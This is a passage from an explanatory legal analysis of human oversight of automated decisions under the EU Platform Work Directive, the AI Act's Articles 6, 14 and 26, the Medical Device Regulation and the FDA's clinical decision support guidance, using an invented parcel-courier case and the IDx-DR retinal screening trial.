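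Article 10 requires a platform to evaluate, at least every two years and with the involvement of workers' representatives, how individual automated decisions affect the people who work for it, including their working conditions and equal treatment. The representatives receive the results, and workers and authorities can request them. If the evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination or a breach of somebody's rights, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off. A count of wrongful suspensions would belong in such an evaluation, but Article 10 does not specify a method, so a platform could try to report only a few averages.

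The platform must also employ enough people for effective oversight. They must have the necessary competence, training and authority, including the authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise punish them for exercising oversight. This protection is unusual among human-in-control clauses, most of which are written as if an overseer who can intervene will be willing to. It might protect a manager whose boss complains about too many refusals. It is less clear whether it helps a manager who loses a bonus for clearing the list slowly, since the employer could say that the bonus rewards speed and is unrelated to overrides.

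The most serious decisions require human control before they take effect. A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or to do something equally harmful to the worker. Unlike Article 22, this rule has no exception for contracts or consent. But it does not define what taking a decision involves, so a platform might argue that clicking "Approve" is enough. That argument looks weak given the requirements for training, authority and sufficient staff, and weaker still after the Amsterdam ruling, but national courts will have to settle it.

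Under Article 11, workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and the platform must name a contact person to discuss the facts and reasons with them. The words "or supported" largely remove the problem that Metikoš identified, because a platform can no longer avoid explaining a decision by adding a human reviewer. If the platform suspends or closes an account, or refuses to pay for work, it must also give its reasons in writing no later than the day the decision takes effect.

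The worker can then request a review. The platform has two weeks to send a precise, reasoned reply in writing. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. In either case, it must also take steps to avoid repeating the mistake.

If the invented courier worked for a platform, they would receive written reasons on the day the account closed, presumably citing the three days of absence. The courier could respond with a letter from the hospital, which is much better than being left with an unexplained message. However, they might still go two weeks without income, since Article 11 does not require the platform to reopen the account during the review. It also does not require a different person to carry out the review, so the same manager could handle the request.

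### Which countries have acted, and whom the rules leave out

EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, according to an EUobserver count cited in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) on the Hungarian site 444. About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status. Stawiska (2026) writes in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that some unions fear late countries will use the occasion to weaken their existing labour laws.

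The delays differ in length. The Czech government has published a draft law and expects its main provisions to apply from 1 January 2027 (Szabová, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, 2026). Germany had not published a draft by late September, when the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, asked the federal government for a bill (Eurofound, *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026).

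Until such laws exist, most platform workers cannot enforce Articles 10 and 11 against their platform. Under general EU law, a directive does not by itself bind private companies if the government has not put it into national law. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a worker may be able to sue the state for the resulting loss. The European Commission can also take a late government to court. On the day of the deadline, it only urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

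ETUC demands that the directive's rules on human oversight be extended to workers outside platforms, but as of early December 2026, no EU law does this. The policy summary in the European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* states that algorithmic management must be transparent and subject to human oversight, but a warehouse worker cannot sue on that basis. National governments could go further on their own, though Germany does not currently intend to, according to Eurofound.

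These other workers depend on Article 22, which may become weaker. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to turn it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus package but separate from the amendment that postponed parts of the AI Act. Under the new wording, a company could decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the same decision. PPC Land still described the change as a proposal in August 2026. If it passes, platform workers would keep their right to a human decision about their accounts, because that right comes from the directive, but an ordinary employee of the parcel company would have much less protection.

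### Cost, speed and scale

Platforms object that they make far too many decisions for people to review, and that some decisions cannot wait for review. This objection is stronger for some decisions than for others.

The objection that human review is too burdensome is weakest for permanent deactivation. In arguing that its fine was disproportionate, Uber pointed out that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. At an hour per driver, one employee could have reviewed all of those cases in little more than three weeks.

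Suspected fraud is more difficult. A platform that waits until Monday morning for a reviewer may let a dishonest driver overcharge passengers all weekend, and outsiders cannot estimate the reviewers' workload because the Dutch authority has not published the number of drivers affected. Uber's point that most suspensions were brief also deserves some weight, but a few days without income can matter more to a driver than a few inflated fares matter to Uber. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, stressed that the drivers lost their income "from one moment to the next". The directive favors the drivers here, because it requires a human decision even for a temporary suspension. A platform that wants to act at night will have to pay someone to work then or find a milder measure, such as holding back the disputed fare until someone reviews it.

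The objection is strongest for fares and trip allocation, because no one can approve every fare before the passenger gets into the car. Yet in 2023 the Amsterdam court counted assigning rides and calculating prices among the automated decisions that drivers could ask about. The foundation WIE International now argues in a Dutch class action against Uber that setting drivers' pay and allocating trips automatically breaches Article 22 itself. If it wins, Uber would have to rely on one of the exceptions or change how it sets pay.

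The directive is more workable for these decisions. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform has to evaluate the whole system every two years, but a person does not have to approve each fare in advance. The platform's cost then depends largely on how many people complain and how often the software is wrong, so a platform with too many reviews to manage can reduce the number by making fewer bad decisions.

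## Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly binds the company that built the software, which has to design it so that a person can oversee it. The GDPR and the Platform Work Directive instead regulate the company that makes decisions about workers. Article 14 applies well beyond employment, but only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

### Which systems are high-risk

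Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, the Act's classification rule, a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that product before sale, as with lifts and many medical devices. A system is also high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The Act excludes systems made or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, so Article 14 does not apply to autonomous weapons.

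The employment entry covers recruitment tools. It also covers software that makes decisions about pay, hours, promotion or dismissal, allocates tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or evaluates their performance. The parcel company's software almost certainly qualifies, even if it only proposes suspensions and the manager decides. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat software as making decisions even where a person formally decides but "significantly relies on the output".

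Under the AI Act, according to the European Commission, human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system, so a vendor cannot change that classification by adding an "Approve" button. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, a person's real involvement in a decision takes it outside the rule.

### How a system can escape through Article 6(3)

Some Annex III systems do work so minor that the full set of duties would be excessive. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider has to show that at least one of four conditions holds:

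- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished text.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without "proper human review".
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions that an official will need.

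The European Commission wants all four exemptions to be read narrowly. Software that scores or ranks people, or sorts documents into "useful" and "less useful", does more than a procedural task. A provider cannot split a ranking tool into harmless-looking modules and exempt each one, because the combined system is assessed as a whole.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Software that rates couriers on their attendance is a clear example.

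The provider decides whether the exemption applies. Before selling the system, it must write an assessment that describes the intended purpose, explains why the system falls under Annex III and why there is no profiling, and names the condition the provider relies on. It must also register the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that postponed the high-risk duties, shortened this entry, so the provider no longer has to summarise its reasons there. A regulator can still request the full assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

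If the exemption applies, the provider no longer has to enable human oversight and the deployer no longer has to assign it. That is sensible for a program that schedules interviews but riskier for one that assembles case files, which can cause a wrong decision without scoring anyone. If it failed to link the dispatcher's notes to the courier's file, the manager would never see them. In its example of a visa tool, the Commission therefore makes the exemption depend on the tool not hiding documents, but the provider is the first to judge whether its product meets this condition.

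### What the provider must build

The first paragraph of Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can "effectively" oversee them while in use. The Act does not define "effectively", the most demanding word in the article.

Under the second paragraph, oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The overseer is therefore supposed to deal with errors the engineers could not remove, which may well be the hardest to notice.

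Oversight must also cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Predictable behaviour includes a tired manager clicking through 400 proposals. A provider could argue, however, that this is careless use of the product for its intended purpose, and the definition allows that argument.

Under the third paragraph, the oversight measures depend on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Providers can build a measure into the system where that is technically feasible, or identify one for the deployer to carry out. At the parcel company, the software maker could show the dispatcher's notes next to each proposed suspension, or write in the manual that the reviewer should phone the depot. Because the article allows "either one or both", a provider may be tempted to put the difficult measures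 in the manual.

The fourth paragraph lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

1. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies. The parcel manager should know that the software sees attendance records and nothing else.

2. They must be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is an odd thing to require of a product, since awareness is a state of mind. A provider might add a warning, or hide the software's proposal until the reviewer has looked at the facts. Both address the bias, but the article does not indicate whether the cheaper option is enough.

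3. They must be able to interpret the output correctly. If a courier has a score of 87, the manager needs to know whether that is a probability of misconduct, a rank among all couriers or a number with no direct meaning.

4. They must be able to decide not to use the system "in any particular situation", or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversal matters after the decision has taken effect. If the courier's account closes at noon, someone must be able to reopen it.

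5. They must be able to intervene or stop the system safely. This is easy for software that produces a list overnight and much harder for a machine in motion.

These four paragraphs do not require a person to approve an output before it takes effect. If it suits the risk, a provider can design for a person who monitors the system and can intervene, or for one who corrects mistakes afterwards. The Platform Work Directive is stricter on this point because it requires a human to decide on suspensions and terminations.

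### The two-person check

Article 14 requires approval in advance for only one type of system, remote biometric identification. Such a system identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. A border gate that only compares a traveller's face with their passport photo does not count as one, but according to the European Commission, it does if it also searches for the face in a criminal database.

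The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks matter because a second reviewer who sees the first one's answer may simply agree with it.

The two-person rule has a broad exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police and border forces are among the most obvious users of this technology, and their false matches can have especially serious consequences.

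Under the European Commission's text of Article 26, police who search recorded footage for a particular suspect still generally need authorisation from a court or comparable authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They also may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output. National law can therefore let one person check a match instead of two, but it cannot remove the human check entirely.

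The two-person check also leaves better evidence than other forms of oversight. Article 12 requires every high-risk system to be able to log events automatically, so that providers and deployers can identify risks and monitor how it operates. For remote biometric identification, the logs must also record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 does not expressly require the logs to record who reviewed a decision or how long they spent on it.

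### What the deployer must do, and where the gap lies

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the regulator and suspend use. It must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them.

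Providers therefore have to make oversight possible, and deployers have to appoint someone to do it, but neither article expressly requires that person to examine any cases.

Suppose the maker of the parcel company's software has built all five abilities into it. The company has sent the manager on a course and confirmed in writing that the manager may refuse any proposal, but the manager still approves 400 decisions an hour. The courier's lawyer would argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, and that nobody can oversee a system effectively at nine seconds per decision. The company would cite Article 26(3), which preserves a deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities when implementing the provider's oversight measures. The lawyer seems to have the better argument, because that freedom concerns how a deployer carries out the measures, not whether they work.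 But Article 26 doesn't specify how much time is enough.

The provider's manual could set a limit on reviewers' workload. Deployers must follow the instructions and implement the oversight measures in them, so an instruction such as "no reviewer should handle more than 40 suspensions a day" would legally bind the parcel company. Providers have little commercial reason to include such a limit, since a product that needs ten reviewers looks more expensive than a rival product that appears to need only one.

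Article 26 also lacks two rules found in the Platform Work Directive, which requires platforms to employ enough overseers and protects them from dismissal or discipline for overriding the system. An overseer whose deployer punishes overrides arguably lacks the "authority" that Article 26 requires, but the directive protects overseers explicitly.

### A worked example: ranking CVs

Suppose the parcel company buys another program to help it hire 20 drivers. The company receives 1,200 applications. The program compares each CV with the job description, gives it a score from 0 to 100 and shows the recruiter the 60 with the highest scores.

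The tool is high-risk. The European Commission gives nearly the same example, a matching tool that produces scores, "top 5 candidates" lists or labels such as "high fit". Recruiters can review and override its rankings, but the rankings remain a primary input for the decision. The exemption does not apply because estimating someone's suitability for a job is profiling. A program can be exempt if it only extracts information from CVs and stores it in a searchable database, or if it checks whether an applicant holds a professional licence.

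Reading 60 CVs at four minutes each takes four hours, while reading all 1,200 would take 80. The company bought the tool to save that time, but a recruiter who reads only the top 60 won't discover good candidates the program has ranked too low. If the program marks people down for gaps in their employment history, for example, it might rank a good driver who spent two years caring for a parent 900th.

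A provider that takes Article 14 seriously would therefore let the recruiter draw a random sample of applications below the cutoff, show which parts of a CV raised or lowered its score, and make it easy to move a candidate up. The article does not mention sampling, but without it an overseer would probably be unable to detect this kind of anomaly.

The provider must also prepare technical documentation showing that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on oversight. The instructions for use must describe the system's accuracy, its known limitations and the oversight measures. The provider of a recruitment tool carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body checks any of this before sale.

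The company needs a recruiter who understands the score, knows about the problem with employment gaps and can depart from the ranking without permission. If the recruiter read another 60 applications from below the cut, the work would take eight hours in total, a tenth of the time needed to read every application. The company must tell applicants that it is using the system. If its own staff can apply, it must inform them and their representatives before it starts using the system.

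A company that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs, instead of buying a system for the task, may take on the provider's duties. Under Article 25, these duties fall on anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The chatbot's maker must cooperate with the new provider, and the 2026 amendment specifies that this includes disclosing known limitations and failure modes. The maker need not do so if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one.

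National market surveillance authorities will supervise most of these tools. If the same corporate group developed both the recruitment tool and the general-purpose AI model it runs on, the Commission's AI Office will generally supervise the provider. The parcel company, as an outside customer, will still answer to the national authority. Under the EU's amendment, the AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to provide access to its system.

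An inspector could reasonably request:

- from the provider, the technical documentation, the instructions for use, the test results and, if it claimed the exemption, the written assessment behind that claim;
- from the employer, the names and training records of the overseers, evidence of their authority, the logs under its control, and the notices to applicants and staff.

Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the provider or deployer if necessary. This could help a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination but cannot test the software. Providers and deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

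The inspector would learn a good deal about the company's ability to oversee the tool, but perhaps very little about whether it actually did so. The log might record that the recruiter opened each of the 60 CVs for three seconds, or it might contain only the scores. The employer has no express duty to record its catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the recruiter changed or rejected, so it may not have that figure to give the inspector.

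### When the duties start, and which systems they miss

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the application of Articles 12, 14 and 26 without changing their text. The date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including CV-ranking tools, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In the recitals, the European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards, late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities.

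The duties apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption covers the whole type and model, so if the maker of the CV tool lawfully sells one copy in November 2027, it can go on selling the same design in 2029 without meeting Article 14. Software that is updated often may lose the exemption fairly soon, although the amendment does not define how large a change counts as significant. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

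For AI in products, the amendment also requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where existing product law already provides equivalent protection. The Commission can then limit requirements such as Article 14 for the systems concerned, which could include medical AI. Under the amendment, the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

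The AI literacy duty in Article 4, which already applies, became weaker. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now have to "take measures to support" its development, and the new text adds that they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The parcel company could probably satisfy this with a short online course. From December 2027, the overseer will also be covered by the training requirement in Article 26, which has no such disclaimer.

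### Standards, guidelines and the missing numbers

A harmonised standard is a technical specification that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard, a provider that follows it can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. Such a standard could define "effectively" in terms a laboratory can test, but in July 2026 the standards for high-risk systems were still late, and lawmakers cited the delay as grounds for postponement.

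The Commission's guidelines on classification are also late. They were due by 2 February 2026, but the Commission didn't release a draft until 19 May. According to the IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, this delay was a key reason the amendment passed quickly, and more than 110 businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

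Even the final version will not explain how to comply with Article 14. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King et al., 2026) notes that the draft covers only whether a system is high-risk, and that guidance on the resulting duties is to follow. The amendment requires this later guidance to cover Article 26 too, so deployers should eventually receive some advice on staffing.

The draft contains one description of good review. For systems that compare a completed decision with earlier ones, the European Commission explains that "proper" human review should be "meaningful and comprehensive" and consider the various elements of the original assessment as well as the system's result. This would rule out a nine-second click, but it is part of one condition of the exemption and sets no minimum time or catch rate.

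Articles 14 and 26 contain three numerical requirements related to oversight: two people to verify a biometric match, 48 hours to obtain an authorisation, and six months for keeping logs. A company could meet all three even if its reviewers missed every error.

### What scholars criticise, and the replies

Article 14 sets no required level of effectiveness, so it is hard to decide how to test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. An inspector with a checklist would confirm that the software has a stop button and that the manager attended the course, and the parcel company would pass. An experiment would give the manager some proposals known to be wrong and count how many the manager approved. This would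 be far more informative, but the result might not hold for another depot, or for the same manager with twice as many cases.

No single catch rate would suit CV rankings, power grids and asylum files, as defenders of the flexible wording can point out, but each provider could still be required to choose a suitable measure for its own product and report the result. The Act may already support such a demand. Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, and these tests must ensure compliance with the Act's requirements, including Article 14. A regulator could therefore ask the maker of the CV tool how it tested whether recruiters notice bad rankings. The provider might answer that Article 9 covers tests of the software and not of its customers' employees, but this argument is weaker for Article 14, which concerns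 what people can do with the software.

Another criticism, made by Laux and Ruschemeier, is that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The software maker must enable the manager to remain aware of the bias, but the parcel company sets the caseload and the bonus. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that the awareness requirement is easy to enforce, and it is unclear how a regulator would prove that a reviewer was not aware enough. They ask whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly. They also propose that harmonised standards hold deployers as well as providers accountable and draw on research into how people work with AI.

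Practical reasons favor starting with the provider. It knows the system best, and one improvement to its screen reaches every customer, while a small employer may not know what to ask for. Deployers also have duties under Article 26, and the Act's fines target companies and public bodies, not the employee using the system. But Article 26 does not mention automation bias or prevent an employer from blaming the manager for a mistake that the workload made likely.

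Article 2(11) allows the EU and its member states to adopt laws that protect workers better than the Act does when employers use AI, and to encourage or allow collective agreements that do the same. A works council with enough leverage could negotiate the limit of 40 suspensions a day, which the software maker has little reason to put in its manual.

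## Medical device rules in the EU and the United States

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has no human-in-control clause. It does not require a person to supervise a device or be able to override it. It still governs the people who use devices quite closely, because manufacturers must address likely user mistakes in advance. For example, a company whose infusion pump has a confusing keypad cannot simply tell nurses to type more carefully.

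### Intended purpose and the order of risk controls

A hospital might use software that looks for bleeding on brain scans and moves suspicious ones to the top of a radiologist's list. The radiologist would still read every scan, but on a busy night might trust the order and leave the last few until morning. If the software missed a patient's bleed, that patient's scan could be among them.

The label, instructions, clinical evaluation and sales material determine a device's intended purpose, which in turn determines the evidence required. If a company promises only that its bleed-detection software will sort scans that a radiologist will read anyway, it must show that sorting helps and that scans lower in the queue do not wait dangerously long. If it advertises that hospitals can skip reading the scans the software marks as clear, it needs evidence that the software can find bleeds by itself.

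Software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, so the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices before sale. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. These rules apply even if a doctor reviews the software's output.

The manufacturer must then work out how using the device could hurt someone, including through misuse that it can reasonably foresee. A tired radiologist who trusts the list too much is an obvious candidate. Annex I of the MDR sets an order of priority for dealing with such risks:

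1. The manufacturer first removes or reduces the risk through safe design. The software could move any scan up the list once it has waited 30 minutes, whatever its score.
2. For risks that remain, it adds protective measures, including alarms if necessary. The software could alert a second radiologist when a scan is still unread after an hour.
3. Information comes last, together with training where appropriate. The manual could warn that the software often misses small bleeds.

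Warnings rank last because they work only if somebody reads them, remembers them when they are needed and has time to act on them. Article 14 of the AI Act does not rank oversight measures in this way, although the Act's article on risk management contains a similar ranking.

The manufacturer's responsibility continues after the sale. Under the MDR, an "incident" includes a use error caused by a device's ergonomic features, and manufacturers must report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days. If several hospitals complain about scans left unread, the company has to consider whether the list's design contributed to this.

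The MDR has much less influence inside the hospital. If a hospital stops reading the bottom of the list, against the instructions, it is using the software outside its intended purpose. The manufacturer's evidence no longer covers that use, and much of the responsibility shifts to the hospital.

### Testing a device with the people who will use it

Manufacturers usually show that they have dealt with use errors by following IEC 62366-1, an international standard on usability engineering. It defines a use error as an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a different result than the manufacturer intended or the user expected, whether or not the user was careless. The standard separates use errors from "abnormal use", a deliberate violation that no reasonable change to the interface could prevent.

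The manufacturer starts by describing the users, the patients and the place of use. A radiologist working alone at night needs a different screen from a daytime team. The manufacturer then identifies what users could get wrong and what harm might follow, and turns the dangerous possibilities into scenarios, such as "an urgent scan is low on the list and 60 others are waiting". While still designing the screen, it runs small "formative" tests to find weaknesses.

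The process ends with a "summative" test of the finished interface. People who resemble the intended users work through the dangerous scenarios while observers record errors and near misses. The observers then ask the participants what went wrong. The company's own engineers are poor test subjects because they already know what every symbol means.

The size of the test determines which problems it can find. Suppose a problem affects a share p of users. One participant runs into it with probability p and avoids it with probability 1 − p. If the participants are independent of each other, all n of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one runs into it is therefore

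1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a problem affects one user in ten (p = 0.1), a test with 15 people (n = 15) has a 1 − 0.9^15, or about 79%, chance of revealing it, so about one such test in five will miss it. In 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended testing at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, so a device for both nurses and patients would need at least 30 participants.

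Rare problems are much harder to find. If a problem affects one user in a hundred, a test with 15 participants has only a 14% chance of revealing it, and the manufacturer would need 299 participants for a 95% chance. Even if none of 15 participants has trouble, a problem could still affect up to 18% of users, at the usual 95% confidence level. Manufacturers therefore need to find out why any dangerous mistake in the summative test happened, even if only one participant in 15 made it, rather than rely on a pass mark.

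The formula also assumes that the problem has a chance to occur during the test, which is a serious limitation for AI. Suppose the software is wrong about 2% of brain scans. If 15 radiologists each read one ordinary scan, there is only a 26% chance that any of them will see a wrong result. To learn how radiologists respond when the software misses a bleed, the manufacturer has to include such cases deliberately. The standard, which dates from 2015 and was last amended in 2020, has no specific rule about this.

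It is unclear whether believing a wrong result counts as a use error. The standard excludes device malfunctions, but software that is right 98% of the time is not obviously malfunctioning when it misses a bleed, and the radiologist who believes it has not pressed a wrong button. A manufacturer that treats the miss only as an accuracy problem may never ask whether its screen made the radiologist more likely to stop looking.

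### The American exemption for software that a clinician can check

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation can take software out of device law altogether. Congress created this exemption in December 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act. The agency's current interpretation is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that replaced a version from 2022. Software has to meet four criteria, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* summarise:

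1. It is not meant to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that records signals.
2. It is meant to display, analyse or print medical information, about a patient or in general.
3. It is meant to support health professionals, or give them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
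4. It is meant to let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on these when deciding about an individual patient.

Software that compares a patient's record with published guidelines and suggests two antibiotics could qualify. It would have to show the doctor the relevant guideline and the facts it used, such as an allergy or poor kidney function, so that the doctor could reach a conclusion independently. The brain-scan software analyses images, so it fails the first criterion regardless of any explanation it displays. An app that advises patients directly fails the third criterion.

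For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, the logic and data behind its algorithm, and how the developer validated it. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unusual patient information. These recommendations cover the second of the five questions, what overseers must know, in more detail than Article 14 does.

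Under both the exemption and Article 22 of the GDPR, a human role can take a system outside the rule. But the Amsterdam judges wanted evidence of what Uber's employees had done, whereas the American criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible. Software does not become a device merely because doctors at one hospital accept every antibiotic suggestion within three seconds. Exempt software needs no FDA review, so its developer does not have to prove to the agency that doctors check the recommendations or notice wrong ones.

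#### Urgent decisions and single recommendations

A doctor with two minutes to act may not have time to review anything. In 2022 the FDA addressed this under the third criterion by excluding all software for time-critical decisions, because it considered automation bias more likely when people have little time. Some critics objected that the statute has no such limit, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

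The 2026 guidance moves urgency to the fourth criterion, which seems a better place for it. Urgency now matters because it may prevent the independent review that the statute requires. According to the National Law Review, the agency will also consider how automated the software is. The publication found at least one passage that still excludes urgent uses under the third criterion, and suggests that the FDA may have left it in by mistake.

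The practical effect of the move is probably small. *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, warns against reading it as freeing urgent software in general from device rules. The FDA's own examples include a program that predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, which the agency still treats as a device.

Neither the FDA nor the AI Act specifies how many minutes a doctor needs to check a recommendation. But under the American rule, software loses its exemption from device law if the intended user doesn't realistically have time to check its recommendation. The developer must then comply with device law, which often means showing the FDA evidence before sale.

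The FDA has become more lenient about software that offers only one recommendation. In 2022 it considered a single specific recommendation to be more than support for a doctor's judgment, which gave developers a reason to list several options even if only one made sense. It no longer intends to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. Chen (2026), in *FDA Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guide*, calls this "a softened stance" and reports that a revised version of the guidance replaced the 6 January text on 29 January.

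This seems sensible, since adding poor options to a list does not help anyone review the good one. But having only one option makes rubber-stamping slightly easier, because a doctor with two at least has to choose.

The "basis" of a recommendation is harder to define when the model is complex. Covington notes that the FDA does not address tools that rely on proprietary algorithms or new kinds of data instead of "well-understood and accepted sources". A doctor can check a suggestion against a guideline, but if a model combines 3,000 variables, the doctor may see the five most influential ones and still be unable to work out whether they were weighted correctly. Few such models would qualify under a strict reading, while a plausible list of factors would be enough under a loose one, although experiments have found that wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced clinicians.

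### IDx-DR and proof in place of a clinician's reading

Some devices make screening decisions without a clinician also interpreting the image. The first that the FDA authorised was IDx-DR, in April 2018. It detects damage to the retina caused by diabetes, which can eventually lead to blindness. Many people with diabetes miss the regular eye examinations that would detect this damage early, and IDx-DR allows a family doctor's practice to do the examination. An assistant photographs both eyes, and the software recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months.

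The company had to show that the system worked when its intended users operated it. Its founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, and colleagues published the pivotal trial in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinal disease at ten primary care sites in the United States. Ordinary staff who had never photographed eyes for medical purposes operated the system after four hours of training. The company could not change the software during the trial.

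For comparison, professional photographers took a more extensive set of images of the same eyes. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these without knowing the software's results. Of the 819 participants with complete data, the experts judged that 198 had more than mild disease.

The software detected 173 of these 198 people, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 others, a specificity of 89.5%. The published article adjusts for how the researchers recruited participants and reports a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Both are above the preset targets of 85% and 82.5%, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2% and so included values below the target. The system obtained usable images from 96% of participants.

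In the trial, the software's results would have sent 238 people to a specialist, who would have discovered at the first appointment that 65 of them had been referred unnecessarily. Another 581 people would have been told to come back in a year, although 25 of them had the disease. Nobody reviews these negative results, so the missed cases would go unnoticed at least until the next screening.

The FDA could accept this because the trial had measured how often the software was wrong, under realistic conditions and against an independent standard. The parcel company has no measured error rate for its software or for the manager who is supposed to correct it. A known error rate can protect people better than a human reviewer can when nobody has measured how many errors the reviewer catches.

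But the proof covers only the trial's conditions or ones close to them. The FDA authorised IDx-DR with a particular camera, for adults aged 22 or over without a previous diagnosis of retinal disease. It warned against using the system during pregnancy, when the disease can progress very quickly. A clinician who notices that a patient is pregnant can adapt, but the software depends on staff not to photograph her. Much of the human control over IDx-DR therefore happens before use, in the choice of patients and equipment.

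The trial also does not show whether a clinician should read the images as well, because it did not compare the software with doctors who looked at the same photographs. A doctor might have caught some of the 25 missed cases or dismissed some of the 173 correct referrals. The company's involvement in the study is another reason to want independent results, although grading by an outside centre and targets fixed in advance limited its ability to influence the outcome.

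European law permits autonomous devices too. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained certification for ChestLink, which reports without a radiologist on chest X-rays that it classifies with high confidence as showing no abnormality.

### How Article 14 fits on top of the MDR

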